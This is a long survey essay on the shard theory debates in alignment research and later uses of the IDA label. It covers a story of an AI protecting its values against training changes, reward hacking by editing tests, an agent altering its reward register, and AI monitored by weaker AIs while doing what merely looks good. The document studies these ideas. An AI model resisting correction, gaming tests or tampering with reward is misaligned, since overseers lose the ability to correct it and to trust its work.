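On 6 October Turner posted *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022), a detailed story about how developers might successfully train an AI to make a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and for the story's purposes he didn't mind that the AI kills everyone. He warned that he was making up many details, and that he expected very capable AI to come from language models rather than this kind of training.

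In the story, a network first learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. By then it should have a concept of a diamond. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or some other shiny white object put in the diamond's place. Like the penalty in the empty blue room, these penalties weaken the influence of signals that happened to be present when the AI earned its reward.

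The developers then offer the AI gambles so that it will want more diamonds, not just some. It gets a negative reward for choosing two certain diamonds and a positive one for choosing a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average. Next, they train it on harder tasks, from chess to complicated mazes, that always end with a diamond. Every task strengthens the diamond shard, while only mazes strengthen a maze shard.

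Eventually the AI understands its own training. If it cares mainly about diamonds, it can foresee that losing this concern would lead to fewer diamonds, so it protects itself against the change. Its shards still interfere with one another. A desire to look at a nearby diamond might make it miss 100 distant ones, although it could have collected those first and looked at the near one afterwards. All the shards can do better by agreeing on a consistent policy, which Turner called a "values handshake".

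Turner left several questions open. The AI might not form the concept of a diamond, or it might come to value something else. The diamond shard might not survive once the AI began to think about itself. An AI that believed it was a robot might also discover that it was running on a server farm, and it is unclear what being near a diamond would mean to it then. He regarded these as ordinary research questions, much easier than designing a reward that a superintelligence can't exploit.

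A commenter questioned the mechanism, which depends on early learning having a lasting effect as successful shards grow at the expense of others. But in a single training step, every input that would have helped produce the rewarded action gets stronger, just as the blue-wall weight did. The commenter suspected that very large networks change so little at each step that the order of learning hardly matters, but admitted that more training data might restore the effect. If the suspicion is right, giving the diamond shard a head start won't protect it. The objection also applies to Turner's July argument, in which the robot cares about trash because it learned about trash first.

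### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI responded on 13 October. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, and that if developers added tasks that require real thinking, the rewards would also strengthen goals connected with thinking, such as understanding the world. He also expected the AI to care about glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to diamonds.

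Turner answered that his curriculum did include demanding tasks, and that extra goals were acceptable if the AI also had a strong diamond shard. He agreed that the AI might learn the wrong goal and called this one of his main worries, but he thought developers could probably prevent it with fairly simple measures. These objections concern one training plan, and experiments on smaller systems could help settle them.

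Soares's remaining objection was that the result of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts. Many people could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but might still drop a nuclear bomb. They could notice this and decide to care more about distant people, or decide that their reluctance to kill people in front of them was just a quirk. An AI with a jumble of diamond-related goals might likewise settle on something other than diamond.

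Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would bid against any such outcome because the outcome would lead to fewer diamonds. He accepted that the process seemed sensitive and that the subject needed much more work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions between values. His reply depends on the diamond shard still having enough influence when the AI reflects. A commenter thought that shards tied to planning, such as one for seeking power, would have the advantage and would treat the others as a person treats an urge to eat ice cream. Turner's story gives the AI a power-seeking shard that is active in most situations, so this worry applies to his plan as it stands.

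Soares and Turner were also partly discussing different goals. Soares wrote about the "diamond maximizer problem", but Turner had said from the beginning that the AI didn't need to maximize diamonds. On 16 December, Turner added a more prominent note that a pure maximizer was not the aim and would be extremely hard to produce. Soares said his criticism applied to shard theory more broadly. His point about reflection does apply to any plan that relies on shards surviving reflection, including Udell's hope for representatives on the inside. But it doesn't count against the founders' account of how people acquire their values, and his bomb example even assumes that human values depend on context.

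### Miller on heritability

On 20 October Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised shard theory's account of human values. He argued that the theory takes something close to a blank-slate view of where values come from, while many studies in behaviour genetics have found that differences in people's values are partly heritable.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that goes along with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple formula is

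h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where r is the correlation between twins. If identical twins' scores on some value had a correlation of 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores 0.3, the heritability would be 0.4. If genes had no influence on what people come to value, the two correlations should be about equal, assuming that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings.

But shard theory does give genes an influence, because the genome specifies the reward circuits. If the theory is right, people with different circuits should tend to learn different values. Identical twins who both get an unusually strong reward from sugar should both develop strong juice shards, even though no gene refers to juice. Heritability measures how far genes account for differences between people, not how they do so. Miller's evidence is therefore compatible with all three of the founders' assumptions.

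The heritability of values shows that shard theory's account is incomplete. A heritable sweet tooth is easy to explain through taste buds and reward, but a heritable difference in religious belief would need a much longer explanation, which Turner and Pope had not provided. One reader of Miller's essay thought shard theory had valuable insights but needed to explain how genes affect the way values form.

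Miller's objection applies to the theory in the founders' restricted sense, which Soares's criticism didn't address. It matters less for the formula for training a network, since a network has no genome. But Turner cited people, the only known general intelligences, as evidence that the shard picture might also hold for AI. If much of what people value turned out to depend on genetic effects that the theory can't yet describe, that evidence would be weaker, and Turner would have to rely more on experiments with trained networks.

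## Three attempts to list shard theory's claims, 2022 to 2023

Kwa, Soares and Miller had all said they were criticising shard theory, but they were criticising different things. Between the founders' main post of September 2022 and mid-January 2023, three readers tried to work out what the name covered.

### Hunch, question, theory and insight

Jacy Reese Anthis had read several of the posts and found the details interesting, but couldn't see the big picture. In *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Anthis (2022) concluded that the name stood for four things in sequence. A hunch leads to a two-part question: how does the human brain ensure alignment with its values, and how can people use the answer to align an AI with its designers' values? Turner and Pope were gradually developing a theory of human values to answer the first part, and insights from that theory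 would, with luck, answer the second.

Anthis used "theory" to mean a falsifiable generalisation of data that a scientific paper can state in a paragraph or a diagram. He thought the founders had so far mostly developed a language for stating such a theory later. He compared this language to Rubin's potential outcomes and Pearl's directed graphs, which let researchers state causal claims clearly enough to test. The word "shard" also seemed less central than he had expected. He thought "value" could replace it in the founders' main post with very little loss, and the posts on reward and on the genome don't use it.

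Turner replied that he and Pope had chosen the word "shard" carefully, but that calling the present version a "theory" may have been a mistake, since it wasn't ready for precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction about an agent trained on mazes in which it starts on the left and has to reach a red exit somewhere in the right half. He expected the trained network to have one component that favours moving right and another that favours moving towards red things, rather than a single search for the exit. The agent might then go right if it sees nothing red and head for a red square if it sees one, doing both competently. Removing the red square, or moving it to the left half, would test this.

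The two also had to sort out the theory's scope. Anthis took the founders' narrow definition to mean that shard theory itself didn't include AI alignment. Turner said he hadn't meant to imply that. He distinguished a shard theory of human values from a shard theory of AI, which did include claims about alignment. Anthis asked which of them the plain name referred to, and Turner said it depended on the context. "I'm working on shard theory today" would mean the AI work, and "the shard theory posts" would mean both. A statement about what shard theory predicts people will do would refer to the theory of human values. He admitted this was still somewhat ambiguous. Anthis's reading of the published definition was a natural one, but it didn't match Turner's usage.

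Another reader objected to the question itself, arguing that the brain doesn't ensure any alignment with its values because people's values often conflict, as when addicts take drugs they don't want to be on. Someone, probably Turner, replied by asking instead how the genome, in a culture like the modern West, reliably produces people who act for the welfare of their family and friends. This question has an answer even if people's values conflict.

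### Nine theses and ten claims

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan published a list of nine theses for readers who already knew machine learning. He warned that he wasn't a member of Team Shard and was probably misrepresenting its beliefs in a few places. He explained what was new in each thesis and then gave his reservations about all nine.

Soares offered Chan $3,000 for the post and suggested some improvements, including a one-sentence version of each thesis. Chan had thought the table of contents was enough, but he added the nine sentences at the top. Soares also wanted a list of "security assumptions", the conditions a plan critically depends on, such as the AI being unable to tell training from deployment. Chan didn't add one, although it would have been the most direct way for critics to see what could make the agenda fail.

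Leon Lang noticed that he and others kept asking whether they agreed with shard theory. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Lang (2023) called this question confused and proposed treating shard theory as "a bag of related claims" and judging each one separately. He didn't read Chan's list first, so that his own would be more independent. Six of his ten main claims don't need the concept of a shard, which supports Anthis's remark about the word. Lang agreed with two of the ten, tentatively agreed with two more and took no position on the other six.

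In the table below, "agentic" is Chan's term for a shard that pursues a specific goal strategically in all contexts. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. A grader is an internal evaluation whose score an agent tries to maximise.

| Claim | Chan | Lang | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards influence decisions in particular contexts | Thesis 1 | A definition, plus a claim that shards are inactive most of the time | In both |
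| Shards use a world model and bid for plans | Theses 2 and 3 | One claim, not yet fully formalised | In both |
| Agents don't by default aim for reward | Thesis 4 | Two claims, about training dynamics and the purpose of reward | In both |
| Dividing alignment into inner and outer problems is misleading | Thesis 8: goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | The division probably doesn't make much sense | Stronger in Chan |
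| People learn their values | Thesis 9: shard theory is a good model of how | People learn most of their complex values during their lifetimes | Stronger in Chan |
| Shards change as the agent matures | Thesis 5: agentic shards will seize power | Shards might bargain and end up with one coherent goal | Stronger in Chan, with a different mechanism |
| Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values | Thesis 7 | A brief mention of an outline for the diamond problem | Stronger in Chan |
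| Values depend heavily on the course of training | Thesis 6 | Implied by the claim about training dynamics | Stronger in Chan |
| Values depend little on the network's architecture | Thesis 6 | Absent | Chan only |
| Alignment researchers should study how people get their values | Background, not a thesis | A main claim | Lang only |
| Reinforcement learning creates actors, not graders | Absent | A main claim | Lang only |
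| Advanced AI might not reason purely from consequences | Absent | A main claim | Lang only |
| Agents generalise competently in several ways | Absent | A brief mention | Lang only |

The lists describe the combination of shards differently. In a footnote, Chan gives a toy model in which each shard i has a number zᵢ, and the agent follows that shard's advice with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

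If an agentic shard and a simple habit both have z = 1, each determines the agent's action half the time. But the agentic shard can steer the agent away from situations that trigger the habit, so training no longer strengthens the habit. If the agentic shard's z rises to 4 and the habit's stays at 1, the habit determines the action only 4.7% of the time.

In Lang's account, every active shard scores each possible action, and the agent applies the same formula to the totals. Suppose one shard scores three actions 3, 0 and 2, while another scores them 0, 3 and 2. The totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the agent chooses the third action, a compromise, 58% of the time. An agent that followed one shard at a time would never choose it, because neither shard scores it highest. Chan meant his model only as an illustration, and said that shard theory makes no specific claims about how bids combine. Lang later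 read Chan's list and called it more conservative on this point than his own, which was more specific and falsifiable. An experiment could therefore refute Lang's account of bidding without refuting any of Chan's theses.

### How independent the lists were

Six of Chan's nine theses (1 to 4, 8 and 9) have fairly clear counterparts among Lang's main claims, so two readers working from scattered posts found much the same core. They differed more on what it implies for alignment. Someone deciding whether to rely on shard theory most needs to know whether developers can reliably shape an AI's values. Chan devotes a thesis to this question, but the closest thing in Lang's post is a single line among claims that had not made the "final cut".

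The agreement between Chan's and Lang's lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because both writers had help from Turner. Chan thanked Turner for several conversations, and Charles Foster, whom the shard theory sequence credits, for substantial feedback. Chan was also apparently a doctoral student at CHAI, where Turner was a postdoc. Turner gave feedback on an early version of Lang's post, which Lang wrote in SERI MATS, the training programme that had included Team Shard. Turner could have corrected the same misreading in both lists, or given both writers an emphasis that readers couldn't find in the posts.

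The lists differ even though contact with the same founder should have made them more alike, which suggests that the posts didn't settle which claims were central. Turner had given Anthis the competent maze agent as his example of a prediction, but it is not one of Chan's theses, and Lang mentions it only among the leftovers. Neither list has an endorsement like the one Christiano gave Zhu's FAQ. People still use both. In March 2026 someone answering the forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* recommended them together.

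### Rival models and a misread claim

Chan had explained thesis 1 by contrasting shard theory with other models of the mind, and two people who had developed such models corrected him. One of them, Steven Byrnes, divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part that steers it. Chan wrote that in this model the steering part contains hardcoded social instincts and complex drives such as disgust or awe, while shard theory allows only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to be innate. Byrnes replied that he more or less held the view Chan attributed to shard theory. He distinguished three things that people call disgust. The reaction, with its facial expression and feelings, is innate. The concept of disgust is learned. People also mostly learn which situations provoke the reaction, though tastes and smells can trigger it directly. Chan added a note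 that his description had been imprecise.

This removed much of the contrast, which isn't surprising because one of the founders had said elsewhere that shard theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes's picture of the brain.

Kaj Sotala had written about minds made of subagents. According to Chan, such models treat each part as a fairly rational agent with its own goal, whereas a shard may be inactive most of the time and needn't plan. Sotala answered that his subagents could also be inactive most of the time, and that some were just habits. They competed by sending bids to a mechanism that learned from past rewards which subagents to favour. Chan apologised for not having reviewed Sotala's work, and said he would have classified it as closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind. Both corrections made theses 1 and 3 look less new without undermining Chan's statement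 of them.

Lang at first misread Turner's claim about "actors, not graders". He took it to mean that training doesn't produce agents with an internal evaluation, and he doubted this because some programs, such as the game-playing MuZero, seem to search for actions with a high predicted value. Commenters explained that an agent can use an evaluation as a tool. A chess program may score positions while planning how to put pressure on the opponent's queen. Turner's claim was that training doesn't generally produce agents whose plans are mainly about the score. Lang said that he had misunderstood Turner and basically agreed with the corrected version. The question mark beside the claim in his post therefore refers to his original misreading.

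### No test for a shard, and no settled view of consequences

Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a given agent. In Lang's definition, the computations in a shard must have helped steer the agent towards reward at some point. For instance, all the computations that led an agent to pick up objects would form its "pick up object" shard.

Lang pointed out a difficulty with this. If an agent does something useless just before an action that earns reward, training will probably strengthen the useless behaviour too. Turner's robot, which picked up trash in a blue room, became more responsive to the blue wall in the same way. By Lang's definition the useless computation isn't part of a shard, but it still influences what the agent does. To tell it apart from a shard, a researcher would have to know how it affected reward during training, which may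 not be possible to work out from the finished network. The researcher would also have to decide how to group the rewards, since the same computations could belong to a juice shard or a broader drinks shard.

Chan suggested looking for shards in agents trained on CoinRun, a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right. Researchers could find the circuit responsible, trace its growth through saved copies of the network, then retrain the agent to pursue the coin and see what changed. This would at least show how a particular behaviour forms, though researchers would still have to decide whether the circuit was a shard.

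The same gap makes some of Chan's own evidence hard to interpret. He argued against architecture independence by citing networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, which represent the numbers as waves. A one-layer transformer used 3 to 5 main frequencies, while a simpler type of network with a similar number of parameters used up to 50. He also compared four transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points. Three used 4 frequencies and one used 3, while an earlier network had used 5. If such small networks vary this much, developers may find it hard to produce exactly the values they want in a large one. But these networks differ in their frequencies, not their values, and without a definition nobody can say which of these differences would count as a difference in shards.

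A reader later told Turner it was a bad sign that the clearest summary of shard theory's claims came from outside his team. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, and said this was why he had started experimenting on a trained network.

Turner had told Lang that shard theory's exact claim about consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions for their expected outcomes) was "not yet out there". Lang admitted that he didn't ask Turner or Pope what they thought because he was impatient to finish the article. He described two extremes instead.

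At one extreme, an agent stumbles on rewards and learns chains of habits that lead to them. Lang compared these chains to trees, with the action that earns the reward as the trunk and the earlier actions that bring the agent closer to it as the branches. Such an agent does what seems right at each step without thinking about the final outcome. At the other extreme, the agent uses a world model to search for the plan with the best predicted outcome. It may then unlearn its old habits and be left with only a few goals, in which case a small change to one of them could have an enormous effect on its behaviour.

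One commenter praised the summary otherwise but expected to disagree with the claim once somebody spelled it out. Shards that are sensitive to the results of the agent's choices are best at steering towards whatever reinforced them, so advanced AI will probably care about outcomes, among other things. A critic who attacks shard theory for denying this could be attacking a claim that no founder had made.

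### Thesis 4 and the odds of an agent that wants reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner claimed that reward wouldn't be an agent's main motive. Chan's thesis 4 is that the reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimises, so it is a mistake to think of the agent as maximising reward. Turner's claim can be true when Chan's is false. Suppose an agent wants coins and doesn't care about reward at all, but every coin earns a reward. This fits Turner's claim, yet someone who assumes that the agent is maximising reward will predict its behaviour very well. Chan's thesis is therefore false of that agent until it meets a situation in which seeking coins and seeking reward would lead to different behaviour.

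A commenter under Chan's post gave probabilities for both degrees of wanting reward. This was almost certainly Turner, since in the same exchange the commenter rejected claims about what training "selects for" unless they came with an account of the mechanism, as Turner did in a signed comment higher up. He put the chance that agents end up making decisions primarily based on reward, or something very close to it, at about 2 to 5%. He put the chance that they care about reward for its own sake at least somewhat at about 60%, and thought people do too.

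If the 60% includes the first group, about 55 to 58% is left for agents that care about reward along with other things, and 40% for agents that don't care about it for its own sake. So Turner thought trained agents would more likely than not care about reward, although a reader could conclude the opposite from the title of the original post. He also said he was pretty confused about the human case and could change his mind fairly easily.

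Chan objected to the claim that reward won't be the main motive. As training covers more kinds of tasks, fewer features, such as the goal's colour, match the reward every time. If ten features match it at first and each new kind of task rules out half of the remainder, on average fewer than one is left after four more kinds. Training should then favour agents that aim directly at some representation of the reward. Chan also doubted his own wording of the thesis as a claim about models. Borrowing a comparison from Rohin Shah, he likened the assumption that agents maximise reward to Newtonian mechanics, which is not strictly correct but a decent first approximation in most situations.

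Turner replied that such arguments prove too much. He repeated that training selects just as strongly for anything else that fits the feedback so far, such as seeking approval only until next year. He imagined a gunsmith who knows natural selection but little biology, and who concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because the rifles would give them a huge advantage. The rifles would give them that advantage, but no series of mutations leads to wolves having rifles.

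Turner applied this to a program that plays the video game StarCraft, in what seems to be another of his comments. Suppose a glitch gives an enormous reward after 300 precise actions. If the program had a 50% chance of getting each action right, it would find the glitch about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts, so training would almost certainly never have the chance to strengthen that behaviour.

The glitch shows that trained agents needn't maximise reward even in training, but it is weaker evidence against Chan's approximation, because someone who assumes the program is pursuing reward will still predict most of its ordinary play. Another commenter said that in situations similar to training, agents will keep choosing actions that earn a lot of reward, whatever they ultimately want. Turner answered "Probably, yeah", but thought he could infer little from this about the values they would learn.

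Byrnes added that programmers don't want agents to cheat for reward, and will choose training methods that avoid it. Chan suspected that they would stop training when some second measure looked good, which would in effect select for a combination of the two measures. Turner disagreed, because the second measure doesn't change the network during training. Picking the best of 12 runs provides at most log₂ 12 (about 3.6) bits of selection. Chan ended up thinking that cheating was quite likely by default but nowhere near inevitable. That is far from 2 to 5%, but Chan was talking about behaviour and Turner about motives, so the estimates aren't directly comparable.

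Lang agreed that agents don't seek reward by default, but he described a way it could happen. An agent with a strong drive to explore becomes highly intelligent, learns that it is being trained, grows curious about the register that stores its reward and finds a way to alter it. He broke this story into eight conditions that must all hold. If each had a 65% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story would be 3%, which is within Turner's range. The story is an objection only to the claim that agents will never seek reward, which neither Turner nor Chan made.

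Programs such as MuZero, which plan by predicting value, are a problem for the general claim but not for Turner's September 2023 version, which covers only model-free policy-gradient methods. A later commenter argued that the narrower version has a similar problem, because a network trained by a model-free method can learn to learn, and the learning procedure it develops may itself model the world and plan for reward.

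## What happened to both names after the founders turned to other work, 2023 to 2026

Turner had more to write about shard theory than he ever posted. In a forum comment some time after March 2023, he wrote that he "got stuck and burned out" before he could get past the introductory material. Some people had told him that everyone already knew the ideas, or that they had invented them long ago, but he didn't think they had understood them. He also felt that many of his intuitions weren't getting across. Developing more theory seemed less important to him when he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He was sick of posting, so he decided to get results from experiments instead.

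Turner was replying to a critic who complained that shard theory wasn't a theory or even a hypothesis. The critic thought it mostly restated a common default assumption among machine learning researchers, that a network is just a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. The critic also thought the founders had ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner answered that he had once written about this in some detail, and that he pictured interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence, not a collection of shallow ones.

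Another reader had already told Turner that the theory didn't explain how simple rules, such as going to a diamond if one is nearby, become shards that negotiate like rational agents. He agreed that the gap was substantial and said he was working on an outline of a program for planning with shards.

One reviewer of the founders' main post partly supported the people who told Turner that his ideas were old. The reviewer thought most of the post's claims were at least approximately true, but almost none of the true ones were original, and the new vocabulary made older research harder to find. Turner later noticed from the forum's review of 2022 that more people had appreciated the posts than he had realised. Someone in the same thread offered to interview him and write the introductory material, which would have been another reconstruction.

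### A mouse with several goals

The experiments used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and the mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching it. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

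Turner's group posted its predictions on 1 March 2023 and its first results ten days later, in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) followed with a paper of the same title in October. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some "decision square", and tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", a reduction in errors of a little over a third.

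The March post reports that the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the mouse were maximising reward discounted for delay, only the number of steps would matter. With a discount of 1% per step, cheese 20 steps away would be worth 8.2 whether it lay just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. Turner had proposed testing for an effect of straight-line distance before the project began, because a cheese shard might activate more strongly when cheese looks near.

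In April Peli Grietzer, with feedback from Turner, published a more careful analysis of the four distances in the March post. It found strong evidence for the two obvious ones, dropped a third as a statistical artifact, and found only weak evidence for the fourth, apparently the straight-line distance to the cheese. This fourth result is the one that best distinguishes shard theory from reward maximisation. The October paper still reports the effect and says the findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions.

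The researchers also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it computes 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They found by eye that 11 channels tracked the cheese. To check, they replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, though they have some other influence too.

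Next, Mini and colleagues changed one number out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese, but this control was only partial. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities, at each step, of moving directly towards it. In 13 × 13 mazes the score averaged 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. If a path has ten steps and the probability is 0.647 at each, the mouse goes straight to the target only 1.3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits the researchers hadn't found.

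In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Grietzer suggested that the subtraction stops the mouse from seeing cheese at that spot, in which case adding the difference would only signal cheese the mouse could already see. The edited mouse often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The March post describes the edits as changing the network's goals, but this one may have mostly changed what the mouse perceived.

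### Which shard claims the mouse tested

A reader asked under the March post what any of this had to do with shard theory. Apparently it was Turner who replied that the theory predicts several goals that different situations activate, each made of smaller parts that researchers can influence separately. He wrote, "So—we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them." He said he wouldn't have tried the project without the theory, but hadn't yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved.

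The first prediction, which is close to the first of Chan's nine theses, has good support. The second has some support, since editing channel 42 affected the mouse differently from editing channel 55. The evidence is mixed for a third claim in the same reply, that researchers can predict an agent's goals from the rewards it received. The training history explains why the mouse tends to go to the top-right corner, but the group had expected only a cheese goal and a corner goal and had dismissed other behaviour as exceptions. In the March post, they call this a mistake that they had only recently corrected, because the mouse's goals were richer than those two. In some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

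The study couldn't test how shards grow, because the researchers examined networks that had already been trained. It also provides little evidence about the central gap in the theory, because the network has no memory from one step to the next and nobody claimed to have found shards in it that negotiate or reflect on their own future.

A commenter doubted that the results would hold for DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment, and expected later algorithms to look even more like pure reward maximisers. The code for DreamerV3 and the maze task was public, so someone could run the comparison. The comparison also matters for Turner's claim about reward, because in September 2023 he restricted that claim to methods that don't use such a model.

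The main text of the October paper never mentions shard theory. It concludes that policy networks may be "well-understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals", which is nearly the forum's definition of an agent made of shards. Someone who read only the paper would not know that it was evidence for an agenda. The change of direction was popular on the forum. The maze post has 334 points on LessWrong, and a May 2023 post on steering the language model GPT-2-XL by editing its activations has 441, compared with 261 for the founders' main statement of the theory.

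### Where Pope differed

In June 2023 Pope gave his own account of the theory on AXRP, Filan's podcast. He agreed with Turner that reward isn't what an agent values, and called reward "the chisel that shapes those values". He also thought the best way to align an AI was to have it form values by the same process as people. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter is more likely to reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes.

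This made Pope optimistic about methods already in use. OpenAI was training its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine its reward. Pope thought RLHF was quite similar to how human values form, and he rejected the view that it was "fake" alignment research.

A commenter, probably Turner, had been more guarded in January 2023, in replies to a post about what shard theory leaves open. He said that alignment might be easy for shard-theory reasons, for example because agents reliably pick up many values, including care for people. But this could be true without anyone being able to know it.

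Pope also pictured the mature agent differently. In Turner's diamond story, the shards eventually agree on a consistent policy. Filan asked whether shards that learned to stop wasting resources would end up acting like a single agent that maximises one quantity. Pope said he used to think they would make every trade that benefited them, but now thought this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict which situations it would face and which shards each would activate. Even 30 shards, each active or inactive, have more than a billion combinations. He expected something more like a negotiated coalition, which also fits poorly with Chan's thesis that agentic shards will seize power.

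Their other disagreement may be less serious than it looks. In a note added to the transcript, Pope wrote that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". He cited an experiment in which image classifiers with different designs learned to recognise images in much the same order. Turner's argument about reward depends on order, because the robot in his example learns about trash before it learns about its own training, and Chan's sixth thesis is that values depend heavily on the course of training. But if networks reliably learn things in the same order, the result can still depend on that order, and developers will find it easier to predict. Pope's evidence therefore counts against a version of the sixth thesis in which small accidents of training lead to very different values, but not against Turner's argument.

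Filan suggested a more pessimistic conclusion, that nobody will be able to steer an agent's values if they depend on which ideas it happens to have when each reward arrives. Pope replied that developers need an AI that wants to remain good, which he considered fairly simple to learn, and don't need to reproduce every human value.

As evidence, Pope described a question he had put to a series of OpenAI models. An AI is considering experimental brain surgery on someone, so it simulates the operation. The simulated patient is delighted with the result but admits they would never have agreed to it beforehand. Two early models gave this as a reason to operate, while GPT-4 described the change in the patient's preferences as a warning sign. This is Pope's own impression of some written answers, and a model that answers wisely about a hypothetical patient may still rely on quite different computations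 when it acts in other situations.

### Nine theses as a substitute for the theory

By 2026 people could look for shards in chains of thought, the reasoning that many language models now write out before they act or answer. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum user proposed re-evaluating the theory in light of this new evidence. The user described the theory by copying out Chan's nine theses, but didn't repeat Chan's warning that he was probably misrepresenting Turner's team in places.

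The substitution then confused the person asking, who had once criticised shard theory on the grounds that a more agentic shard would eventually take control. Chan listed this as one of the theory's own claims, so they wondered whether it had been a criticism at all. Chan's list can't settle that, and Turner's and Pope's accounts of how shards combine suggest different answers. The person decided to reread the old shard theory articles.

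In an answer from March 2026, one respondent called shard theory "dangerously incomplete". The respondent said it describes current language models fairly well, since they aren't maximisers and don't treat reward as their target. But smarter systems may form a concept of reward itself, rather than of the things that usually come with it, and may become more coherent as they reflect on their goals. The respondent treated both changes as the default outcome of greater intelligence. If so, shard theory would hold only until the systems became most dangerous. The respondent argued from general considerations, however, and quoted no chains of thought, although the question had offered these as the new evidence.

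It is hard to tell from current models' behaviour whether they seek reward. In reward hacking, a system earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to edit the tests. It might be seeking reward, or it might have learned to make tests pass by any available means. To tell which, researchers could let it raise its recorded reward directly, without touching the program or the tests. Only a model that reliably did this instead of the task would be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A transcript in which the model mentions its score would be some evidence of reward-seeking, but the model might be treating the score only as a sign that the tests had passed.

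### IDA as a method of self-improvement

People who used the name shard theory were at least still trying to describe the founders' ideas, but the name iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) moved further from its original meaning. By then, Christiano had moved on to eliciting latent knowledge. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts how AI might develop at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In its March 2027 section, IDA is one of two breakthroughs behind a new system, Agent-3.

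In the scenario's version, amplification means spending much more computation on each answer, by letting the model think longer or running many copies, and keeping only the best results. Distillation and repetition work much as they do in Christiano's cycle. The scenario's precedent is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searched through possible moves and then learned to choose well with less searching. Early versions of the method depended on tasks with clear right answers, such as mathematics and coding. By the scenario's 2027, models can also judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, so the method extends to many other tasks.

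No human takes part in this loop, and the description doesn't require either step to preserve alignment. OpenBrain's safety team takes up alignment separately in April. It uses weaker AIs to monitor Agent-3, but can't tell whether its systems are trying to follow instructions or seeking reinforcement. Agent-3 isn't plotting against the company, but it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, which Christiano's strengthened overseer was meant to prevent.

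A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the evidence for the scenario's claim that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before". The claim links to the 2018 paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, who tested only toy tasks and left real-world ones to future work. The critic concluded that the scenario had no basis for extending the method from tasks with clear answers to everything else.

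The critic is right that the paper doesn't report even a minor success with general intelligence. But the link may not have been meant to support the forecast, since it is attached to a sentence about the past. A commenter pointed out that nobody can cite papers from 2027 yet. The critic doesn't mention that amplification meant splitting up questions in the 2018 experiments, while in the scenario it mostly means thinking for longer and discarding the worse attempts. Success with one therefore wouldn't show much about the other.

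### A company's models "trained using" IDA

At least one company, Deep Cogito, has adopted the name. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (8 April 2025) announces five language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and says they "are trained using Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company started from existing Llama and Qwen models, amplified them with methods such as chain of thought, answer checking and sampling several responses, and then trained each model to internalise the results. VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* reports that the company's founder described the approach as a novel alternative to RLHF and likened it to AlphaGo's self-play. A 2025 Clay-Atlas blog post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, traces the approach to the 2018 paper.

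Deep Cogito calls IDA an "alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". Christiano also wanted to get past the limits of an unaided human, but by strengthening the overseer in every round. Deep Cogito presents the overseer as a limit on the model's intelligence, and wants the model's capability to depend on computation and the efficiency of the loop instead.

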